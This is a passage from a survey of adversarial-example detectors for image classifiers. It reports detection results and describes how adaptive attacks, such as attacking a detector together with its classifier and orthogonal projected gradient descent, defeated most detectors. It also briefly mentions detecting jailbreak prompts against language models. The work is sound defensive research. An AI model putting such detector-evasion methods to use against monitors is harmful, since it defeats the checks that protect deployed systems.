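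Examples made with the fast gradient sign method were the easiest to detect for the damage they did. DeepFool's were among the hardest, and those from the iterative attacks were in between. Attacks limited by the L2 norm were usually slightly harder to detect than their L-infinity counterparts. Attaching the detector to a middle layer worked best for most attacks, but a later layer worked best for DeepFool.

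How well a detector worked on an attack it had not seen in training depended on both that attack and the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the iterative attacks recognised fast-gradient-sign examples, but not the reverse. Detectors trained on the iterative attacks also did fairly well on DeepFool, while those trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks. Changing the norm within the same method made little difference.

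Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a different classifier, VGG16. The table gives the detector's accuracy for each combination.

| Detector trained on | Tested on fast gradient sign | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
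| Iterative, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The ImageNet results partly reverse those on CIFAR-10. Detectors trained on DeepFool did best on unfamiliar attacks, with at least 81% accuracy on each. A detector trained on the iterative L2 attack was 90% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on the L-infinity version, although detectors had stayed accurate after a change of norm on CIFAR-10. The test set contained only 500 photographs, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger. A defender could not have predicted from one dataset which attacks a detector would miss on the other.

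Detectors trained on weak perturbations recognised stronger ones from the same attack, but not the reverse, which matches Gong and colleagues' finding. Results on ImageNet were generally good, but when Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the weakest version of the iterative L2 attack, its accuracy stayed at chance. A detector trained on a version three times as strong still recognised the weak one with 78% accuracy. The weak perturbations therefore did contain a detectable pattern that the first detector had not learned, so a detector's failure is only weak evidence that no pattern exists.

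From these results Metzen and colleagues concluded that perturbations made for individual images are "sufficiently regular to be detectable". Many different universal perturbations work on the same network, and they reasoned that many different perturbations might also work on a single image. If attacks produced these irregularly, a small detector could not learn a rule that holds for new images. Their detector did learn one, so they inferred that the attacks they tested produce perturbations in a fairly consistent way. They suggested that the detector detects small movements off the data manifold towards a nearby class boundary, in line with boundary tilting.

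This reasoning suggests that particular attacks produce regular perturbations. It does not show that every perturbation that fools the classifier has the same regularity, because the detector was given only perturbations from those attacks. Metzen and colleagues accepted this in part, and proposed that future attacks could add randomness to make their perturbations less regular.

They also tested an attacker who knew the detector and tried to fool both it and the classifier. Changing each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, this attacker reduced the detector's accuracy almost to chance and the classifier's to below 30%. The detector had done well against attackers who ignored it.

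Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector against the informed attacker. They generated new adversarial examples throughout training, rather than preparing them once, and aimed each at the current version of the detector. Training was stable, although the detector could have kept forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy however the attacker balanced fooling the classifier against fooling the detector.

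This recovery is substantial but leaves many errors. If the errors fall equally on clean and adversarial images, a detector with 70% accuracy falsely flags three clean images in ten. The test also used the same kind of informed attack as the training, so it provides little evidence of how the detector would perform against a different kind.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the original detector recognised about 99% of fast-gradient-sign and JSMA examples. When they used a stronger attack, even without trying to evade the detector, the best version they managed to train caught 81% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. On a service that receives 100 adversarial images among a million, it would catch about 81 of them and wrongly flag about 280,000 clean images.

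When they took the detector into account, they evaded it with perturbations averaging 0.227 instead of 0.169. These were 34% larger, but the images still looked the same as the originals. They describe retesting only a detector trained on a fixed set of examples, so it is unclear how the version retrained against informed attackers would have done.

### The principal components that nobody uses

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, specified a regularity themselves instead of relying on a network to find one. They used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the pattern of pixel changes along which a dataset's images vary most. Each later component is the pattern, perpendicular to all earlier ones, that accounts for the most remaining variation. MNIST images have 784 pixels and therefore 784 components. Any image equals the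 average image plus some amount, called a coefficient, of each component.

Their detector works in three steps:

1. It computes the image's coefficients.
2. It divides each coefficient by that coefficient's standard deviation in the training data, so that for clean images all coefficients vary by a similar amount. This is called whitening.
3. It takes only the last components, such as those from the 700th onwards on MNIST, and measures how widely their whitened coefficients are spread. A wide spread suggests an attack.

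The detector was based on the idea that adversarial perturbations put unusual weight on components in which clean images hardly differ. Against the fast gradient sign method, it had an AUC of 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Against an iterative attack, its AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and between 0.92 and 0.93 on the other two datasets. On MNIST, every fast-gradient-sign example lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

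Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by requiring the last coefficients to have a normal spread. Under that constraint, they could not make any adversarial MNIST digits, and they failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on MNIST with their own attack and also found that clean and adversarial digits were alike in the early components and very different in the last ones. They then looked at what those last components were.

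The makers of MNIST placed each digit in the middle of a larger blank square, so pixels along the border are almost always zero. Principal component analysis ranks patterns, called components, by how much they vary. Patterns made up of border pixels hardly vary, so they come last. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training data.

An ordinary attack isn't designed to avoid the border, so it slightly changes pixels there as it does elsewhere. Those pixels are zero in a clean digit, so the change shows up in the last components. Whitening then magnifies the change by dividing each component by its standard deviation. For a component with 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, that is about 10⁻¹⁵ times the overall spread of the data, so even a tiny change becomes enormous. This probably explains the 10 billion standard deviations.

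In effect, the detector checked whether the image's blank margin had been changed. That margin is a peculiarity of MNIST, and an attacker can leave it unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

A blank margin can't explain the high scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on CIFAR-10, because its images don't have one. The most likely explanation is the type of attack. Their fast-gradient-sign perturbations changed each pixel value by about 10/255, for an L2 size of about 2.2, roughly 13 times the average in the retest. Changing every value by the same amount also resembles strong pixel noise, which spreads over all the components, including those that clean images barely use. The smaller perturbations in the retest did not show this pattern.

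### Removing the last components

If adversarial perturbations depended on the last components, a classifier that ignored those components should be much harder to fool. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) built classifiers that kept only the leading components of each input. Their method is more a way to weaken attacks than to detect them, but it tests the same idea. They reported that a successful attack had to change the input up to five times as much, even when the attacker knew the whole system. Accuracy on clean inputs usually fell by only 0.5% to 2%.

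Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The most robust kept 25, and fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as large as fooling the one that kept all 784. But these were simple fully connected networks, and almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to fool and more accurate. Reducing the images to their leading components before passing them to a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

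The experiment also counted against Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which looks only at the last components. Adversarial perturbations often change those components, but they don't have to. An attack on a classifier that sees only the leading components leaves the last ones as they were in the clean image, so the detector can't detect it.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied principal component analysis to a network's inner layers. At one late layer of VGG-16, adversarial images varied less than clean ones along the first 500 to 700 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A classifier based on the last components separated adversarial from clean images with over 99% accuracy.

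Li and Li themselves abandoned that classifier because the last components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the detector could erase the trace without spoiling the attack. They instead collected statistics from each convolutional layer, including principal-component coefficients and extreme values, and built a cascade of simple classifiers. If a classifier is confident that an image is normal, the cascade accepts the image. Otherwise the image passes to the next layer's classifier. On ImageNet photographs attacked with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, the cascade was 83% accurate for the network AlexNet and 91% accurate for VGG-16. Li and Li expected it to resist gradient-based attacks because its statistics do not have usable gradients.

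The cascade failed even without an attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from their stronger attack, and its first stage caught 62% of attacks on MNIST with a false-positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a false-positive rate of 40%. False positives accumulated over the stages, and the full cascade rejected 92% of clean MNIST digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the ImageNet experiment, but they argued from earlier work that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack.

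Li and Li also tried replacing each pixel of an adversarial image with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. This raised the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five guesses from almost none to 73%, compared with 86.5% for the original photographs. The result suggested that the perturbations were fragile patterns of fine, local changes.

Against the stronger attack, blurring still corrected about 80% of examples that had only just crossed into the wrong class, but perturbations about three times as large still fooled the network after blurring. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who knew about the blur did not need larger perturbations, by treating the blur as one more layer of the network and attacking the combination. The examples that blurring corrected were fragile because the attack had stopped at the first image that fooled the unblurred network.

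Researchers later returned to principal components with other measures. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) reports a detection rate of 93.36%, though its method does not suit small inputs.

### Comparing groups of images

Even if adversarial images differ from clean ones on average, the difference may be hard to detect in a single image. Grosse and colleagues therefore tested batches of images, and were the first to use the maximum mean discrepancy to look for adversarial examples.

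They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. A suitable statistical test should therefore detect the difference, given enough examples.

The maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart two sets of images are. It uses a large family of smooth functions, each of which turns an image into a number. The discrepancy is the largest gap that any of these functions produces between its average over the first set and its average over the second. If both sets come from the same source, this gap should be small. Resampling the images many times shows how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed, and the test reports a difference when that happens less than 5% of the time.

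On MNIST, the test detected the fast gradient sign method in all 200 repetitions with a batch of 50 examples. Batches of 100 were enough to detect JSMA, and 10 were enough for an attack on a linear classifier. Even with 500 examples, the test did not detect a decision-tree attack that changed about one pixel per digit. Grosse and colleagues also found that mixing clean images into the batch made attacks harder to detect, which is a serious drawback for a service that receives few attacks. The test also cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial.

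The test also reacts to harmless changes. Grosse and colleagues measured a discrepancy of about 0.11 between two sets of ordinary digits. JSMA examples raised it to 0.14, while mirrored digits, which are not attacks, raised it to 0.31.

Carlini and Wagner ran the test on examples from their stronger attack and found no difference with 100 MNIST digits, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This result does not contradict the theoretical argument, which implies only that an ideal test with unlimited examples would find a difference. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples. Later work on that problem includes *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and *USAD* (2026).

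### Density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, began from the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They measured this at the classifier's last hidden layer, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. If φ(x) stands for that layer's output for image x, their density score is

density(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

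over all training images s of the class that the network assigns to x. The number σ sets how quickly the contribution of a training image fades with distance. An image labelled "dog" gets a low score if the network's internal description of it is unlike that of the dogs in the training set.

An adversarial example might still be close to the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a second measure. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. They kept dropout on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied. The variation should be large if an image lies near a class boundary.

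They compared adversarial images with clean images and with images containing equally strong random noise, a comparison that many other detector tests left out. A simple classifier that combined both measures had an overall AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 results varied with the attack.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images with higher uncertainty than the original | Images with lower density than the original | AUC of the combined detector |
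|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Iterative, stops when the label changes | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| Iterative, continues well past that point | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 version | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The two iterative attacks differ only in when they stop, but they changed uncertainty in opposite directions. An image just across the decision boundary gave unstable outputs, while one pushed further into the wrong class usually gave more stable outputs than the clean image. An attacker could therefore control the uncertainty by choosing how far to push the image. Density worked as a detection signal against both attacks.

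Carlini and Wagner found that density failed to detect adversarial images on CIFAR-10, even against a fixed attack. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the clean image it came from, which means it was more typical of the wrong class, by this measure, than the original was of the right one. No threshold that flags low densities can work when this happens.

The signal probably reversed mostly because the retest used a different version of the attack from the one behind the 92.4% in the table, though the networks also differed. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, which changes few pixels but changes them a lot. Their perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.70, 16 times the CIFAR-10 average in the retest.

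On MNIST, the density test detected the stronger fixed attack. To evade it, an informed attacker had to increase the average perturbation size by 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, which was large enough that people could begin to notice the changes. Carlini and Wagner succeeded with perturbations of the same size when the attacker had to estimate density from 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%.

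Dropout uncertainty performed best in the retest. It detected 75% of the stronger fixed attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack also failed, and the detector caught 60% of its examples. They traced the failure to the way they had combined the two aims, which made the optimisation difficult. They then looked for perturbations that produced the same wrong label in many randomised copies of the network, and 98% of those evaded detection.

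This required larger perturbations. Their average size rose to 3.68 on MNIST, nearly enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. A perturbation that works with any random selection of units has to be about as strong as one that transfers to a different network. The MNIST perturbations transferred to a separately trained network 90% of the time without adjustment.

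### What the retest settled

Each successful evasion is a small perturbation that fools the classifier without showing the property the detector measures, so that property cannot be intrinsic to adversarial perturbations. This holds even though the attacker searched specifically for a perturbation that evades the detector, because every adversarial example comes from a deliberate search. Carlini and Wagner also found that six of the ten methods worked significantly less well than their inventors believed even against the fixed attack, which ignored the detector.

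Carlini and Wagner wrote that there are "no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. They ruled out the properties that ten methods measured on two datasets of small images, but a property that nobody had yet measured could still separate the two. They also did not test several detectors at once. Hendrycks and Gimpel had recommended this because they expected that an attacker could satisfy any one narrow measure but not a varied group.

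The methods also differed in how much they hindered an informed attacker. Training a second network to recognise attacks added little protection. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, since a perturbation that can fool one network can also be made to fool a second. They considered simple measurements of raw pixels too crude to detect attacks. Dropout was the only method they did not regard as completely broken, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

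## Signals inside the network, 2018–2021

After the 2017 retest, most new detectors ignored the pixels and measured how the network responds to an image. Researchers reasoned that an adversarial photograph of a cat still resembles a cat in the network's first layers but a dog in the last, so somewhere in between the network should process it differently from an ordinary photograph of either animal. They tried several ways to measure this difference, and some clearly beat the density and dropout scores of 2017 in their first tests.

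### How fast an image gains neighbours

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, a circle of twice the radius contains four times as many. In a solid, a sphere of twice the radius contains eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives the dimension of the surroundings. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between an image and its k nearest neighbours among clean images:

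LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ))

The distances are between the outputs of a network layer, not between pixels. The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away. An image slightly off the data manifold should have such neighbours, much as a point above a sheet of paper is about equally far from all the nearest points on the paper. Ma and colleagues reasoned that because attacks can change every pixel, they push images off the manifold, to places where the nearest neighbours come from several different parts of the data.

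Density scores can miss the difference between normal and adversarial points. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial one had the same density and the same number of close neighbours, but their local intrinsic dimensionalities (LIDs) were about 1.5 and 4.4, respectively.

Their detector computed the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a random batch of 100 clean images, and a simple classifier combined the results. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.82 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.99 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. When they trained it only on fast-gradient-sign examples, it still reached 0.93 on the Carlini-Wagner attack. They also tested an attack designed to lower the LID, which failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset and the version of the detector.

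### Distance to the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compared an image with the average of each class. They computed the average output of a layer for each class, and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how the outputs vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix to rescale ordinary distance, so that a given difference counts for more in a direction in which clean images hardly vary. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class:

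score(x) = −(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

Here f(x) is the layer's output, μ is the average of the nearest class and Σ is the covariance matrix.

For example, suppose a layer has only two outputs. Dogs centre on (0, 0) and cats on (12, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 3 in the first output and 0.5 in the second. Because the outputs are uncorrelated, the scaled distance divides the difference in each output by that output's standard deviation, then combines the two results. An attack moves a photograph of a cat to (0, 2).

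| Image | Layer output | Plain distance to dog average | Scaled distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (4.5, 0) | 4.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| Altered cat | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | −16 |

In plain distance, the altered cat is closer to the dog average than the ordinary dog is. In scaled distance it is much farther away. If dogs follow a bell curve in both outputs, about a third of them lie beyond a scaled distance of 1.5, but only one in 3,000 lies beyond 4. (The altered cat is even farther from the cats, at 5.7, so the dog class determines its score.)

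The example also shows how the score could fail. The boundary between these two classes is at 6 on the first output, whatever the value of the second. The altered cat would therefore also be labeled "dog" at (0, 0), where its score would be perfect. Only its second output looks suspicious, and experiments must determine whether an attacker can correct that output with a small change to the pixels.

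Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to think that a trained network's outputs for each class might follow a bell curve. If the classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier's. They found that assigning each image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own labels. They preferred the distance to the softmax probabilities because a network can assign a very high probability to a class even when the image is far from all its training data.

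The full detector combined the scores of several layers. The table gives AUCs for a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, first with a detector trained on the attack being tested, then with one trained only on the fast gradient sign method.

| Attack | LID, same attack | LID, fast gradient sign only | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, fast gradient sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
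| Iterative | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The Mahalanobis score did better than LID throughout, though both scored much lower on DeepFool when they had not been trained on it. LID's AUC of 0.82 on the Carlini-Wagner attack is well below the 0.99 that Ma and colleagues measured on the same dataset with a 12-layer network. The attack settings may have differed too, but the gap suggests the strength of the signal depends on the network.

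Clean images of unfamiliar things can also have a large Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues designed the score to detect these as well as attacks, and with a network trained on CIFAR-10 it separated photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 0.99. A service that used the score to detect attacks would therefore flag many unusual but harmless images.

### Disturbing the input

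Another group of detectors changes the image slightly and measures how the output changes. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added random noise. They suspected that common attacks find perturbations that depend on the exact pixels of one image, so noise should partly undo them and push the output back towards the true class. Clean images should not show this shift, because no attack has moved them away from their true class.

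For an image labelled y, and for every other class z, they measured how much noise raises the logit of z relative to the logit of y, on average. They then compared this shift with what is usual for clean images:

score(z) = (average shift towards z − usual shift) / usual spread

Suppose the logit for "dog" leads the logit for "cat" by 5 before noise is added and by 3 after. If this lead typically shrinks by 0.5 on clean images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score for "cat" is (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3. The detector flags the image if any class's score exceeds the threshold for that class. The class with the highest score is also a good guess at the true label, and a classifier built on these scores correctly labeled 92.7% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images.

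Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27. This contradicted a simpler explanation, that adversarial images lie unusually close to a boundary. But an adversarial image was typically about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, and the original class surrounded it in most random directions.

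Against PGD, the test detected 99.1% of attacks on the best CIFAR-10 network and falsely flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% of attacks, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. With a false-positive rate of 0.2% and 100 attacks among a million images, about one flag in 21 would be correct, far better than most earlier detectors would manage.

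*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies the image by reducing the number of colour levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, or averaging similar patches. This merges many slightly different images into one, which leaves an attacker fewer differences to exploit. The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the original and simplified images. If the original gets 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", and the simplified version gets 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The detector uses the largest score from several simplifications, because each one suits a different kind of perturbation.

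Together they caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1.3%, detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 62%.

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' detector caught every example from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method. This reverses the usual order, since most other detectors catch fast gradient sign examples most easily. Xu and colleagues suspected that simplifying an image removes small perturbations well and large ones badly. If so, their detector depends on perturbations being small, and an attacker could escape it by using larger ones.

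### Paths through the layers

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, most directly tested the idea that an adversarial image's label changes inside the network, for example from cat to dog. At every layer, they gave the image the most common label among its five nearest clean neighbours. An ordinary image's label may change in the early layers but usually settles later. They used clean images to estimate how often the label changes between each pair of adjacent layers. For each image, they then added up the log probabilities of the label changing or staying the same at each step. If 1% of clean images change label at a late step, a change there adds ln 0.01, or about −4.6, while no change adds about −0.01.

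Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, between 30% and 40% of the false alarms were clean images that the network had mislabelled, although it mislabelled only 6.3% of images overall. Those alarms could still help a service that wants to catch any kind of error.

Qiu, Leng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, looked at which connections carry the decision. They began at the output for the chosen class and kept the smallest set of incoming connections that supplied at least half of its value. They repeated this for each unit they had kept, back to the first layer, and called the result the image's effective path. The path of a class combines those of all its correctly labelled training images. The similarity score is

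similarity = connections shared with the class path / connections in the image's path

Qiu and colleagues scored each image by the share of connections in its path that also belonged to the class path, the connections that the class normally uses. An image with 900 of its 1,000 connections in the class path scores 0.9. Adversarial images scored lower than clean ones because they reached the wrong class through connections that the class does not normally use. When the researchers traced paths from the network's second choice instead, adversarial images scored higher than clean ones, because that choice was often their true class. A weighted combination of the two measures gave AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95 on MNIST. On ImageNet, AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 for most attacks and were higher for a deeper network than for AlexNet. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

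### Misleading gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, including LID. They found that seven seemed strong because they interfered with the gradient that attacks follow. A defence can do this by including steps that have no useful derivative, by adding randomness, or by making the calculation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In each case, the search for an adversarial example can fail even though many exist. They bypassed six of the seven defences completely and one partially. By changing each pixel value in CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.031, they reduced accuracy under the LID defence to 5%.

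They also listed warning signs that a test has failed in this way. One is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Such an attack could turn the cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog, which any good detector would accept. Ma and colleagues' own adaptive test shows this sign, because it penalised large perturbations without forbidding them and still failed on nearly every image. Its failures were therefore better evidence of a weak search than of a strong detector.

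Katzir and Elovici chose nearest-neighbour labels partly because these have no gradient, which they expected to block simple attacks. Athalye and colleagues' results are a good reason not to count the missing gradient as protection.

The noise test did better in its designers' own evaluation. Roth and colleagues attacked it with perturbations made to work under the same noise, and it still caught 71% to 81% of them, with false-positive rates of 3% to 5%. Within months, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presented a way to bypass it. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past it and twelve other defences. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they traced the test's weakness to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

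*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explained why so many detectors had survived their first adaptive tests. Those tests usually combined two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, in one weighted sum. The search often overshot one aim and missed the other. For instance, it might produce an image that the detector scored as entirely normal but the classifier still labelled correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues called this "perturbation waste". Their attack, which avoids it, defeated four previously unbroken detectors, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 0% and each detector's AUC to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

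One of the four methods, the honeypot defence, plants weaknesses in the network during training and flags images that trigger internal activity similar to that triggered by the planted weaknesses. Another, Dense Layer Analysis, trains a second network on the first network's internal activity. The other two are the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images.

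| Detector | Designers' own result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| LID | Adaptive attack failed on at least 95.7% of images | 5% accuracy left on CIFAR-10 (Athalye and colleagues) |
| Noise test | Caught 71–81% of adaptive attacks | Bypassed by attackers with full knowledge (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues) |
| Honeypot | Attack succeeded on 2% of images | Attack succeeded on 100%, at a 5% false-positive rate (Bryniarski and colleagues) |
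| Dense Layer Analysis | 74% accuracy on the hardest fixed attack | AUC below 0.5 (Bryniarski and colleagues) |

The honeypot result hardly depended on the threshold. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

These detectors measured quite different things but failed for much the same reason. As in the example of the altered cat, the network could mislabel an image without showing the unusual activity that the detectors relied on.

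### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can argue that a detector is useful even if it can be beaten. Xu and colleagues accepted that feature squeezing is not immune to an informed attacker, but argued that it makes the attacker's task much harder. They tested an adaptive attack that other researchers had designed against it. The attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary version. It succeeded on 68% of digits when the changes were unlimited, though many of the results were visibly odd, and on 1% when each pixel value could change by at most 0.3, a common limit for MNIST.

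When the detector randomly varied the cutoff it used to turn grey pixels black or white, the unlimited attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three cutoffs raised it to 47%, with still larger changes.

These figures support the argument less than they seem to. An unlimited attack that fails on a third of digits shows the same warning sign as the LID test, so a better search would probably have succeeded more often with smaller changes. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that existing attacks with stronger settings could easily get past the detector with little visible distortion. This fits the suspicion that the detector depends on the perturbations being delicate. Twenty seconds per image is also a short time for most attackers.

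Bryniarski and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence against the defences having made attacks permanently harder. Their attacks stayed within the perturbation limits that each defence's designers had set, so they did not need more visible changes. On one graphics processor, the attacks took a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. The new method required changing only a few lines of code, so attackers needed little expertise to use it once it was published.

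The case for detectors is stronger when the attacker cannot learn that they exist. A standard attack made without feedback may well be detected at the high rates reported in the original papers. But such an attacker often has no access to the classifier either, and must prepare the perturbation on a substitute. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples made for a different network, so it was weak in the situation where secrecy should help most. Keeping only the detector's parameters secret is not enough, since Carlini and Wagner had already evaded a trained detector by attacking a copy.

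An attacker who can query the system may also learn about the detector from its rejections. In 2020, *Beware the Black-Box* reported no known earlier study that had tested the noise detector against an attacker limited to queries. But queries also give the defender more inputs to examine. Feature squeezing flagged between 20% and 25% of attack attempts that failed to fool the classifier, well above its false-positive rates, so a service might notice an attacker before the attack succeeds.

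### The scores in 2026

Researchers still use these measures, often as a starting point for new detectors. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls the Mahalanobis distance a standard score for adversarial examples and applies it to language models, measuring how far a model's internal activity on a prompt lies from its activity on legitimate prompts. The paper reports that this works well for several types of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

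For images, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, write that LID and the Mahalanobis distance often become less effective on deeper networks and complex datasets. Their detector returns to disturbing the input. It flips, blurs and compresses an image, then measures how much the label and the network's internal activity change. On small ImageNet photographs it had an AUC of 0.92 across five kinds of attack, including patches and rotations as well as small perturbations. They had trained its first stage on the same five kinds, and they list adaptive attacks of unfamiliar types among the remaining risks.

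Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, also note that many detectors remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Yet they give results only for the fast gradient sign method, an attack from 2014, and they report how much it harms the robot's vision model but not how often their detector catches it.

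## Frequency spectra, image statistics and marks of particular attacks, 2018–2025

While some researchers searched the network's inner layers, others described the image itself as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. Engineers had long used this description to separate noise from signal, and these researchers hoped it would reveal perturbations too faint to notice among the pixels.

### Images as sums of waves

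The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, which are regular stripes of light and dark. For example, a row of four pixels with values 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 is the sum of a constant 0.5 and a wave of +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. That wave changes sign at every pixel, so it has the highest frequency the row can hold. Broad shading, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, has a low frequency.

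For one colour channel X of N by N pixels, the strength and position of each wave come from a coefficient

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (m, n), and l and k count how often the wave repeats in each direction. The coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave and its phase gives the position of the stripes. The squared magnitudes add up to a fixed multiple of the image's squared L2 size, which engineers call its energy. One can therefore work out what share of a perturbation's energy each frequency carries.

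Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of a photograph's energy lies at low frequencies. Adversarial perturbations look like fine speckle, and many researchers assumed they were high-frequency noise. Early defences seemed to support this, because blurring an image or compressing it as a JPEG removes fine detail and undid some of the first attacks. If perturbations were generally high-frequency, a defender could filter them out, or measure them at the frequencies where photographs have the least energy to mask them.

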